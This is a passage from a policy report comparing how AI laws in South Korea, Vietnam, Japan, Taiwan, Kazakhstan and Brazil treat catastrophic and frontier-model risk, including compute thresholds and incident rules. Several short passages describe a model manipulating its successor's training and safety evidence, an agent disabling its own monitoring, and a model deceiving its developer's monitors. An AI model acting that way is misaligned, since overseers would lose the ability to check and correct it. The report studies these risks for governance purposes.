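# How catastrophic-risk concerns enter AI policy outside the leading AI powers

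## What counts as a catastrophic AI risk, and how can it enter a country's policy?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that an AI system contributes to mass casualties, economic damage on a national scale or an irreversible loss of human control. Discussion of it centres on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train these models on very broad data, and users can apply them to almost any task, from translation to programming. A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the models, but people use them nearly everywhere. A government may therefore have to deal with the consequences of a dangerous model even if it has no frontier developer on its territory.

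Most AI policy addresses deployment harm, which is harm from using an AI system in a particular setting, such as a biased credit decision or a wrong medical translation. These harms are common, and existing consumer, health or discrimination law often covers them. Catastrophic risk, by contrast, comes mainly from what a model can do, regardless of who uses it.

Much of the vocabulary came from AI companies. Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework in September 2023, and other developers have since issued their own. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research organisation GovAI, such frameworks served as a foundation for frontier AI laws in California and New York and for the European Union's AI Act.

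### Four pathways

Developers have described biological misuse more concretely than any other pathway. The fear is that a model could supply expertise that an attacker lacks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for models that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Such a model might guide a graduate with no laboratory career through steps that used to need a specialist, enabling them to release a known pathogen. A further threshold covers models that could take the place of one of perhaps a few hundred leading experts, allowing a well-funded team to develop new weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

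In cyber misuse, someone uses a model to find and exploit weaknesses in software. For example, an attacker could point a model at a power grid's control systems, and the model could find an unknown flaw and use it to cut the supply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* reserves its highest cyber level for models that could find and exploit such flaws across many well-defended critical systems without human help. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have already exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Those cases show that the capability exists, but they are much weaker evidence of how likely an attack with mass casualties is.

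Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. In the nearest-term version that Anthropic describes, a model that does much of an AI company's technical work manipulates the training of its successor and the evidence that staff use to judge whether the successor is safe. The science of measuring this risk is new. OpenAI calls its levels for loss of control exploratory, except those for AI that improves itself.

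Systemic disruption can happen without an attacker or a model that disobeys its operators. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a Geneva Graduate Institute study by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, discusses a scenario from the International AI Safety Report in which finance or healthcare comes to depend on a few AI systems. If a country's main banks all screen payments with the same foreign model, one faulty update could stop payments at all of them at once. This is the least clearly defined pathway. The International AI Safety Report also counts market concentration and energy use as systemic risks, and Ebner and colleagues accept that not everything the report lists is catastrophic.

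### How many deaths, how many dollars

Legislators who want to regulate catastrophic risk have to define how much harm counts as a catastrophe. California did so in September 2025 with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The statute, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

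New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had its own definition of severe harm, but lawmakers later replaced it with California's. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a law firm's summary of the original bill, describes a ban on deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. The governor signed that version in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment replaced "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk". The current text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, matches California's definition almost word for word.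 Instead of the ban, the amended law relies on published safety frameworks, incident reports and a disclosure statement. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

| Text | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | more than 50 dead or seriously injured | more than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, original version (superseded) | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | at least $1 billion |
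| RAISE Act, as amended (2026) | more than 50 dead or seriously injured | more than $1 billion |
| OpenAI's legal-compliance framework (2026) | more than 50 dead | $1 billion |
| OpenAI's own safety framework (2025) | thousands dead or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic's own safety framework (2026) | no figure | no figure |

OpenAI appears twice because it uses two definitions. Its *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) still calls the foundation of its approach, sets a financial threshold at least a hundred times higher than the one it uses to comply with California law. Anthropic's main policy no longer uses numbers and instead uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. The statutory definition is in Anthropic's separate compliance framework for SB 53, which covers cyberattacks,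 weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control.

These texts change so fast that even careful readers can get them wrong. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) gives the 100-person figure for New York and a numerical definition for Anthropic, but neither matches the current text.

The numbers are also only half of the legal definition. In both states the harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of a few listed things:

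- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Some of the pathways above fall partly outside the law's definition, and a country that copied it would have the same gaps. A criminal who closely supervises a model during a cyberattack is arguably providing human oversight, so the attack may not qualify however much damage it does. The payments failure is a single incident and might well cost more than $1 billion, but a faulty update is not on the law's list.

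It would also borrow a dollar figure that fits California. One billion dollars is about 0.025% of California's roughly $4 trillion annual output, but 10% of a $10 billion economy. This is a reason to use a relative measure, such as the 5% of GDP that Ireri and colleagues propose.

### Rules that follow the use and rules that follow the model

Once policymakers have defined the harm, they still have to decide what should trigger a legal obligation. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses two quite different triggers.

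Most of the Act sorts AI systems into risk tiers, legal categories that set obligations according to how a system is used. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It treats uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control as high-risk, and suppliers of systems for those uses must meet requirements that include a risk management process throughout the system's life. Chatbots and deepfakes carry disclosure duties, and most other uses carry few duties or none. The power of the underlying model hardly matters to these tiers, so a simple program that ranks loan applicants is high-risk, while even the most capable model is not if it is used to draft birthday cards.

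A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models, and its strictest rules apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk arising from the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train it, exceeds 10^25. A developer can argue that its model lacks those capabilities, and the European Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. The developer of a covered model must test it, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These are examples of a "duty on frontier models", a legal duty triggered by a model's capability or training compute, whatever the model is used for.

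California imposes the same kind of duties, but SB 53 sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and keeps its heaviest obligations for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would fall under the EU presumption but outside the Californian law.

Legislators like compute as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, but it is only a rough measure of danger. California's legislature acknowledged this in its findings, where it wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed making capability the main test and using revenue and spending thresholds to cover very large developers.

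A legislature can easily copy the AI Act's use-based tiers and leave out its chapter on models. The resulting law will look European, but it won't require anyone to check whether a model could help build a weapon.

### Which countries

The United States and China build most frontier models, and other governments study the rules and institutions that the EU and the United Kingdom have created. This report covers Asian countries other than China, along with Oceania, Latin America, Africa and the Gulf states.

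That boundary is disputable, especially for South Korea and the Gulf. South Korea produces much of the world's advanced memory for AI chips, funds work on its own large models and has said it wants to rank third in AI, behind the United States and China. It has also written a compute threshold into law. The United Arab Emirates has released its own Falcon models and is building one of the largest data centre sites outside the United States with American partners. Saudi Arabia has set up a state-backed AI company, Humain. One could reasonably call all three countries aspiring AI powers and leave them out.

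The case for including them is that the strongest models their citizens and companies use still come from abroad, so their governments, like others outside the leading powers, are exposed to risks from models they don't control. But their ambition to build powerful models affects how to read their policies. When South Korea regulates such models, it is partly regulating domestic companies it hopes to have, so its example may not carry over to Kenya or Peru, where a similar law would apply only to foreign companies.

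### The forms the concern can take

A government can take up catastrophic risk in several ways, and a binding law is only one of them.

- A stated principle, in a national strategy or an international declaration. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*, for instance, calls for human oversight, but as Ebner and colleagues point out, putting such principles into practice remains largely voluntary.
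- A testing body, usually under the name of AI safety institute: a public body that tests advanced models and advises government on their risks. The British one studies cyber, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems.
- An entry in a national risk register, the government's ranked list of the emergencies it prepares for. An entry places no duty on developers. It can give an emergency agency a reason to write a plan and rehearse it.
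- A supervisor's warning, as when a central bank tells the banks it oversees to prepare for AI-driven cyberattacks. The letter may not be law, but the supervisor can inspect the bank next month.
- A binding duty, with a penalty behind it. Under the RAISE Act, developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and a large developer that fails to do so risks a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

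The list runs roughly from weak to strong, but a warning from a supervisor with real powers may change behaviour sooner than a statute that nobody enforces. On paper, a country can also impose a binding duty without having a domestic industry. New York's law applies to models deployed or operating in the state, even if they were developed elsewhere, and any country could write the same clause. A developer might comply to stay in a small market, or it might withdraw.

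Counting the word "risk" in a policy document is a poor way to find concern about catastrophic risk, because a bill can use the word throughout and refer only to tiers based on how AI is used. "Catastrophic" is a better clue but not a reliable one, since Ebner and colleagues apply it to disinformation and socioeconomic disruption as well as to loss of control. "Risk tiers" can also mislead, because OpenAI uses the phrase for levels of model capability, nearly the opposite of its legal meaning.

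What a policy text requires people to do is more informative than the terms it uses. A bill might label hiring, lending and policing as high-risk and require employers, banks and police forces to assess the impact of their AI systems. If a foreign company then released a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the bill would not require anyone to test the model for that ability or tell the government about it, and no official would be responsible for asking. The bill may be good, but it does not cover catastrophic risk. A two-page letter from a banking supervisor could cover part of that risk without using the word "catastrophic" if it obliged banks to plan for AI systems that find flaws in the software they all share. Such a letter would identify a large-scale harm, connect it to what advanced models can do and give a particular institution a task.

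## Which laws in Asia place duties on the most capable models?

Of five AI laws passed in Asia since late 2024, only South Korea's places a duty on frontier models. The laws in Vietnam, Japan, Taiwan and Kazakhstan have no compute threshold. The Korean duty applies to very few models, possibly none, and the maximum fine for violating it is about $20,000. Still, it is the region's clearest example of lawmakers preparing for models more dangerous than existing ones.

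### South Korea's three conditions

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026. Two days earlier, Kim Kyeong-man, who heads AI policy at the Ministry of Science and ICT, told reporters that more than 80% of the Act's provisions promote AI, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부 "AI기본법, 위험 대비 제도일 뿐…과도 규제 아냐"* (2026).

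The rest of South Korea's AI Basic Act regulates AI in three ways. Companies must tell users when a product runs on generative AI, and must label its output. They have extra duties for "high-impact AI", the Act's term for systems that make important decisions in areas such as energy, health care, hiring or lending. Article 32 sets safety duties for "high-performance AI", a Korean term roughly equivalent to frontier AI. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that one system can fall under both the high-impact and high-performance rules.

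Article 32 leaves the compute threshold to the decree, which adds two further tests. BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), a filing by a software trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, lists the conditions. An AI falls under Article 32 only if it meets all of them:

- its training used at least 10^26 operations in total;
- it uses the most advanced AI technology;
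- it poses a risk of widespread and significant impact on human life, physical safety and fundamental rights.

The first figure is the total number of operations used in training. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* gives it as operations "per second", which would measure a computer's speed.

An earlier draft of the decree contained only the compute figure and left the other criteria to a notice from the minister, as Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* explains. The final decree includes all three conditions. A separate notice, still a draft in August 2026, covers how companies should carry out the duties and count their compute.

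Because a model has to meet every condition, the second and third can only reduce the number of models covered. A state-of-the-art model with an obvious capacity for harm is exempt if its training took 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. A model well above the threshold may become exempt once newer ones have overtaken it. The third condition is also close to circular. Developers learn whether a model endangers many lives through a safety assessment, but Article 32 requires the assessment only if the model poses that danger, so a developer that hasn't done one may sincerely believe its model is exempt.

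### One trillion parameters, 17 trillion tokens

Developers can estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that it trains on. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models only these "active" parameters count.

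A model with 1 trillion active parameters and 17 trillion training tokens comes out just above the Korean threshold:

6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^26

With 16 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10^25 and the developer would have no duties under Article 32, although the two models would probably be hard to tell apart in use. The same model would cross the EU's 10^25 presumption threshold after only 1.7 trillion tokens.

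The rule of thumb covers the main training run, but BSA reports that the ministry's draft notice counts "any training-related computation", including data preparation and fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model). Developers may leave out computation that made no substantial contribution to the model's capabilities, though the draft does not define "substantial".

This matters for companies that build on other people's models. Suppose a Korean company fine-tunes the 16-trillion-token model with another 5 × 10^24 operations, bringing the total to 1.01 × 10^26. If the change counts as a "substantial modification" and the model meets the other conditions, the Korean company takes on every duty in Article 32, including assessing risks from training it never saw. The original developer has no duties, because its model was below the threshold. BSA's objection seems right to the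 extent that the company with the least information would have the most to document. The case should be rare, though, since that much fine-tuning would take half the EU's compute threshold for a whole model.

Other gaps are more serious for catastrophic risk. Training a specialised biology model with 40 billion parameters on 9 trillion units of genetic sequence would take about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, around 2% of the threshold, yet the model might be more useful to someone designing a pathogen than a much larger chatbot. Developers can also train a small model on the output of a large one, a method known as distillation. A small model with 100 billion active parameters, trained on 40 trillion tokens, would need 2.4 × 10^25 operations, also below the threshold, even if it gained much of the large model's capability. It is unclear whether the large model's own training would count towards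 the total.

Training compute also does not reflect what users do with a finished model, such as letting it reason for longer, giving it tools or running thousands of copies together. Better training methods make the threshold less effective too. If developers learned to get the same results with half the compute, a new model as capable as the one in the example would need only 5.1 × 10^25 operations and would fall outside the law.

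Many developers keep parameter and token counts secret, so outside officials often can't confidently estimate a model's training compute. The ministry depends on companies to report when they cross the threshold.

### What a covered company has to do

A company covered by Article 32 must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of the AI, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the minister (김, 2026, *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*). An earlier draft of the notice gave companies three months after confirmation to submit their results, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

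The August 2026 draft also requires companies to report incidents. A company would have 24 hours after learning of an incident to tell the ministry, then seven days to describe its first response. A final report, due within 15 days, would cover the cause, the scale of the harm and a plan to prevent a repeat. BSA considers this too fast and points to California, where developers usually have 15 days to report and a 24-hour deadline applies only when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

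Under the draft's definitions, a model falls under Article 32 only if it threatens widespread harm. But the draft defines "risk" for those models as the likelihood of harm to "a person's life, body, or fundamental rights", so companies could have to report an injury to one person. BSA points out that fundamental rights in the Korean constitution include privacy and property, and fears that companies would flood the ministry with reports of minor errors.

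The draft could also miss the kind of event that matters most for loss of control. It defines a safety incident as a case in which a risk has materialised, or in which a malfunction or similar cause seriously harms public safety. If a model deceived its developer's monitoring system during ordinary operation and staff caught it before anyone was hurt, the company could argue that it had nothing to report. California's law explicitly covers some deception of this kind. BSA quotes that provision in a footnote but suggests that Korea limit reports to specified severe harms, such as death, serious injury or major property damage. That would reduce paperwork but exclude more of these events from reporting.

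### A fine worth 16 minutes of revenue

A company that breaches the safety duties in Article 32 would risk a fine for the breach only if it ignored a ministry order to correct it. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* lists three acts that the Act punishes with an administrative fine of up to 30 million won: failing to appoint a required local representative, failing to tell users about AI, and failing to comply with a corrective order. Cooley adds refusing an inspection.

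The maximum fine of 30 million won is a little over $20,000, about a fiftieth of New York's maximum for a first violation. For a company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won, it equals about 16 minutes of sales. The Act also applies to foreign companies that serve Korean users. A foreign company without an office in the country must appoint a local representative if its annual revenue exceeds 1 trillion won, or if it passes a lower threshold for AI revenue or one for daily users.

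Cooley notes that the ministry can also order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety. Obeying would cost the company far more than any fine, but the fine for disobeying is subject to the same 30 million won cap. The law therefore relies heavily on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the government, which may work better with a Korean company than with a foreign developer that has no office in the country.

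Even these sanctions are largely on hold. The government promised a grace period of at least a year, so it cannot end before 22 January 2027. Jie (2026) reports in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that officials may extend it. During this period the ministry will investigate and fine companies only in exceptional cases, such as fatal accidents or serious human rights violations, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부, AI기본법 시행 임박…"AI 산업 진흥·신뢰 우선"* (2026). The duties themselves already apply, as a lawyer points out in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (정, 2026).

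### Does any model qualify?

In January 2026, Kim Kyeong-man of the ministry said that no AI in Korea or abroad met the criteria for the safety duty, and described the duty as a precaution against much more powerful AI in the future.

The ministry does not appear to have publicly designated any model since. 김's account of Article 32, published on 14 November 2026, names none. The lack of designations proves little, however, because the duty applies to any company whose AI meets the conditions, whether or not the ministry has announced it. A company could in principle have submitted its results privately.

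The January statement is also hard to reconcile with what developers have done elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic both have compliance frameworks for California's SB 53, which has the same compute threshold as the Korean law and applies to companies that have trained a model above that threshold or have begun to. So at least some models had probably crossed the threshold by early 2026, or were about to. The best models surely use "the most advanced AI technology". The ministry may have concluded that none of them posed a widespread risk to life and rights, or it may have lacked the compute figures. Kim's reported remarks do not make clear which. Developers have released stronger models since, so the January answer is a poor guide to the current position.

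On 3 August 2026, Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine colleagues introduced a bill that would give the state more direct power by letting it designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. They argued that the Act does too little about high-risk models and cyber threats (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). A June bill would require companies to set limits in advance on what AI agents may do and to manage the risks of connecting them to outside systems. Lawmakers filed nine amendments between 22 June and 3 August, many of them about labels, training data or workers' rights.

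Lawyers also see agents as a weak point of the Act. Kang Ji-won, of Bae, Kim & Lee, argued in November that it is still unclear who owes which duties. Procedures for assigning responsibility and compensating victims when an AI acting on its own causes an accident are also inadequate, according to 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*.

### The argument over compute

ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours light regulation, wants South Korea to remove compute from Article 32. It objects that compute measures the resources that went into a model, while harm depends on how people use it. Different types of AI also need very different amounts of compute, so a threshold that suits language models may miss a powerful vision model. A little further training can change a model's effects considerably, and progress in chips and algorithms soon makes any fixed threshold obsolete. ITIF proposes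 that the country's AI safety institute instead test systems after release in sectors such as health care, finance and education, track their failures and publish the results.

The ministry argues that the duty should be ready before extremely powerful AI arrives. It treats compute as one of several factors in deciding which AI the duty covers, and doesn't claim that compute measures danger. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *22일 세계 첫 'AI 기본법' 전면 시행…'미완의 출발'* explains the underlying concern more plainly than the legal text does, saying that the duty was introduced with the possibility of uncontrollable, highly advanced AI in mind and aims to prevent serious harm to society. In Jie's report, Kim Kyeong-man described the rules as "the most basic level of global consensus".

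ITIF criticized the decree while it was still a draft, and the final version partly addresses that criticism. A large but harmless model need not fall under Article 32, because it would not meet the third condition. The extra conditions do not extend the article to small but dangerous models, so ITIF's technical criticism still holds for those.

Its alternative, testing after release, has a larger problem, at least for catastrophic risk. Such testing works for harms that are frequent and reversible, such as those from a diagnostic system that performs badly in certain hospitals. But if a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, tests in hospitals, banks and schools are unlikely to reveal that ability, and the first real-world evidence may be an outbreak. A developer that has published the model's weights (its parameters) can't recall them.

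Compute would be easier to defend as a filter for choosing which developers have to test their models before release. What happens next would depend on the test results. A threshold lower than 10^26 would suit this use better, since a developer flagged by mistake would only have to do one round of testing. The ministry could also add specialised biology models by name. The third condition would then have to be dropped or applied only after the tests.

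In March 2026 the ministry set up a working group to review the Act. BSA, which takes part, expects the group to consider whether a compute threshold is still appropriate. Unlike ITIF, BSA wants the ministry to postpone the notice and make clear that the duty applies to models rather than to the many products that companies build on them. The government shows little sign of wanting a much stricter regime. In Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 'AI 책임' 부과… "한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다"* (2026), the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, called for responsible development rather than a slowdown.

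### Vietnam requires human control but sets no test for models

Vietnam appears to take loss of control more seriously than South Korea does. The National Assembly's *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025* (No. 134/2025) took effect on 1 March 2026. Article 4 makes it a basic principle that people keep the ability to control and intervene in "all decisions and behaviors of AI systems". Article 7(4) forbids obstructing, disabling or falsifying the mechanisms for human supervision, intervention and control.

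The prohibition protects only control mechanisms "as prescribed in this Law", and the law prescribes them mainly for high-risk systems, which providers must design so that people can supervise and intervene. The prohibition also applies to people and organisations, so an engineer who switches off a high-risk system's monitoring breaks the law. But if an AI agent switches off its own monitoring without being told to, it is hard to say who has committed the prohibited act.

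The incident rules in Vietnam's law would be more useful in that case. A "serious incident" includes an event that is *likely* to cause significant damage to life, property, cybersecurity or public order, so a near miss can count. Developers and providers must then urgently fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also request a suspension. These rules apply to AI systems in every risk tier. Vietnam's law is broader on near misses than the Korean draft notice.

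Article 9 sorts systems into three tiers:

- High-risk systems can cause significant damage to life, health, legitimate rights, national or public interests, or national security.
- Medium-risk systems can confuse or manipulate users who don't realise that they are dealing with AI or its output.
- Low-risk systems are all the others.

Article 7 of the enacted law prohibits certain acts, such as using AI for harmful deception or to exploit vulnerable people. Some secondary accounts also list a fourth tier of banned systems, but that tier comes from a draft and is not in the enacted law.

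Under Vietnam's AI law, providers classify their own systems based on the effect on rights and safety, the sector of use, the number of users and the scale of the impact. The criteria do not include compute or performance on a safety evaluation. A future list of high-risk systems could still include a general-purpose chatbot with millions of Vietnamese users, because high risk depends on the damage that a system is "capable of causing" and the prime minister issues the list. The provider would then have to show that it met the law's requirements on risk management, data, documentation and human oversight, but the law would not require it to check whether the chatbot could help someone build a weapon.

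The later articles do mention general-purpose models, but as something for the state to build. Under Article 16, the state invests in foundation and general-purpose models as part of national AI infrastructure. Article 18 prioritizes research on them and on language models for Vietnamese and ethnic minority languages. Neither article places a safety duty on the developers of these models.

One provision of Article 16 requires important AI applications in essential sectors, as listed by the prime minister, to run on national AI infrastructure to ensure "safety, security, and controllability". This could reduce the risk of systemic disruption by making Vietnam less dependent on foreign servers, which a foreign company or government might cut off. But it could also put many essential services on shared infrastructure, where one fault would affect them all.

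Article 29 provides for administrative and criminal penalties but leaves the details of the administrative ones to the government. Under the same article, if a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the organisation that deployed it must normally compensate the victim. That organisation can recover the money from the provider or developer only if the parties have agreed to this. A Vietnamese hospital that uses a foreign model might therefore have to pay for damage from a fault it could not have detected.

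### Japan, Taiwan and Kazakhstan

Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, mostly places duties on the government. It creates a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and provides for a national AI plan. Businesses have a general responsibility to cooperate with government measures. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance, but the Act does not provide for fines.

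Taiwan's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2025, also mainly instructs the government. It lists principles, including human autonomy, and directs the digital ministry to develop a framework for classifying risks. Kazakhstan's law, signed in November 2025, is closer to Vietnam's, with risk tiers, prohibited uses and labels for AI-generated content.

| Law | Trigger | Main duty | Regulator | Penalty | Loss of control |
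|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, Article 32 | 10^26 operations, most advanced technology and widespread risk | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents, report results | Ministry of Science and ICT | Up to 30 million won for ignoring a corrective order | A reason for the duty, but not one of the conditions |
| Vietnam | Three risk tiers | Classify systems; assess high-risk ones before use | Ministry of Science and Technology | Administrative or criminal; no amounts in the law | Human control required; ban on disabling it |
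| Japan | None for particular models | Cooperate with government measures | AI Strategy Headquarters | None | No specific rule |
| Taiwan | Risk classification, left to later rules | Mostly duties on government | National Science and Technology Council, with the digital ministry | None in the Act | Human autonomy and oversight as a principle |
| Kazakhstan | Risk tiers and prohibited uses | Manage risks; label AI output | Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development | Administrative fines, in a separate code | General principles only |

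Only the Korean law could require a foreign developer to check whether its model helps with pathogens and to report to a ministry, and only if the model met all three conditions. Vietnamese authorities could act once an incident had happened or become likely.

South Korea's example may spread, though perhaps without Article 32. Frederico Costa, who leads AI and data policy for Asia-Pacific and Japan at Amazon's cloud business, says he often mentions the country in talks with governments developing their own frameworks. His praise was for the decision to spend the first year on guidance before enforcement, according to *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026).

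## Why do Latin America's AI bills follow the EU but largely omit its rules for frontier models?

Latin American legislators borrowed the part of the EU's AI Act that sorts uses into risk tiers and mostly left out its chapter on the most capable models. No AI law or major bill in the region has a compute threshold like South Korea's. Brazil has gone furthest. A bill its Senate passed in December 2024 would place extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI that poses "risco sistêmico" (systemic risk). But the bill defines that risk by its effects on people's rights, without mentioning what a model can do, and most of the duties concern documentation.

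The first Brazilian draft is older than the EU's rules for frontier models, which explains part of the omission. Timing can't explain why countries that started later also left those rules out. A likelier reason, at least in Brazil, is that hardly anyone in the debate asked for them.

### What the Brazilian Senate passed

Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of Brazil's Senate, introduced PL (*projeto de lei*, or bill) 2338/2023 in May 2023. Senator Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur in charge of the text, rewrote it several times, and the Senate approved his version on 10 December 2024. The official record, the Brazilian Senate's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), lists only four senators against it.

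In the bill the Brazilian Senate (2024) adopted, Article 13 bans AI of "excessive risk", such as systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities in harmful ways. Article 14 lists twelve high-risk uses, including recruitment, university admissions, self-driving vehicles and border control. Developers of high-risk systems and organisations that use them must test and document the systems and assess their impact on fundamental rights. Other systems carry fewer duties, and for most of them even the initial assessment of their risk level is voluntary. Gomes wrote in *Complementação de Voto*, a report from a week before the vote, that he had changed this assessment from an obligation to good practice in order to encourage economic freedom.

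Some of the high-risk rules come close to addressing catastrophic risk. The list of high-risk uses includes AI safety devices in power and water networks if they could endanger people and interrupt essential services. Regulators can also add to the list, and their criteria include a "high potential for systemic damage, such as to cybersecurity" and opacity that makes a system much harder to control. However, they would be adding applications of AI, so a model that its developer sells for no particular purpose would be hard to include, even if it could help someone build a weapon.

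### Systemic risk without a threshold

Article 4 of Brazil's bill defines systemic risk as the "potential negative adverse effects" of general-purpose and generative AI that significantly affect the fundamental rights of individuals and society. Under the EU's definition, the risk must arise from high-impact capabilities. The Brazilian definition is broader in that it could cover a chatbot without such capabilities that discriminates against millions of people. It could also cover mass deaths, because the Brazilian constitution protects the right to life, but a drafter concerned mainly with pathogens would probably have worded it differently.

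The definition is also slightly unclear about which systems it covers. "General-purpose and generative" might mean that a system has to be both, but Gomes accepted an amendment adding generative systems to the relevant article, which suggests that either is enough. The bill's definition of generative AI mentions text, images, audio, video and software code. A specialised model that designs genetic sequences would fall outside it unless a regulator treated the letters of DNA as text.

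Under Article 29, the developer of a general-purpose or generative system must assess its expected risk levels, "including potential systemic risk". If the developer finds such a risk, Article 30 requires it to do several things before commercial release:

- describe the model;
- document tests and analyses meant to identify and manage "reasonably foreseeable risks", as far as is appropriate and technically feasible;
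- document the risks that it could not reduce;
- use only lawfully collected data and publish a summary of the training data;
- design the system to save energy, and write clear instructions for those who build on it.

If a developer found that its new model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, it would probably have to treat this as a systemic risk and document the tests. If it could not remove the ability, it would have to document that too. Article 30 would not stop it from releasing the model or require it to send this documentation to a regulator. A regulator that found out could still intervene, because the committee's version of the bill allows preventive measures where AI may cause irreparable harm. A developer that never ran the test would be harder to fault, because the bill does not require any specific test.

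| The EU's chapter on models | The Brazilian Senate's text |
|---|---|
| Presumption of high-impact capabilities above 10^25 operations | No compute threshold |
| Risk arises from high-impact capabilities | Risk is a significant effect on fundamental rights |
| The Commission can designate a model | The data protection authority can reclassify a system |
| Testing includes trying to provoke dangerous behaviour | The developer documents tests for foreseeable risks |
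| The developer must keep the model secure | General duty to ensure the security of all AI systems |

Brazil has no systemic-risk tier in the EU's sense, but the Senate's text places duties on general-purpose systems whatever people use them for, including those released under open-source licences. Because the text has no compute threshold, a developer couldn't escape these duties by training a small but dangerous model. The weakness is that the developer makes the first judgement about its own product. South Korea's third condition, a risk of widespread harm, has the same flaw.

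The version of Brazil's bill that the Senate's committee considered would allow fines several hundred times South Korea's maximum. Companies could be fined up to 50 million reais (roughly $10 million) per infraction, or up to 2% of their group's revenue in Brazil. Regulators could also suspend a system's development, supply or operation.

### Human control, incidents and weapons

The bill has no provision specifically on loss of control. Human supervision is one of its general principles, and Article 8 requires high-risk systems to let supervisors understand them and intervene. The same article waives this requirement if supervision is "demonstrably impossible or involves disproportionate effort", though the company must then take "effective alternative measures". This exception is odd from the point of view of catastrophic risk, because it lifts the duty to supervise when nobody can supervise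 the system, which is close to what people mean by loss of control.

The bill also exempts research, testing and development done before a system reaches the market, except tests in real-world conditions. If a model manipulated the training of its successor, as in Anthropic's near-term scenario, this would happen inside the company, probably abroad and before there was a product to regulate.

The incident rules are more promising. Article 42 would require companies to report serious security incidents, including "when there is a risk to the life and physical integrity of people", which suggests that a near miss could count. Interruptions to critical infrastructure and serious damage to property or the environment would also qualify. The authority receiving the report could order the company to reverse or limit the effects. But the duty would start only after each sector's regulator had set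 a deadline and criteria for what counts as serious, whereas South Korea's draft notice already sets deadlines.

Article 13 also bans autonomous weapons, which the bill defines as systems that can "select and attack targets without additional human intervention" once activated. This looks like the bill's clearest provision against mass violence, but Article 1 exempts AI that is "developed and used solely and exclusively for national defense purposes". The ban would therefore not cover an armed drone developed only for the Brazilian army. It would still apply to police forces, private security companies and criminals.

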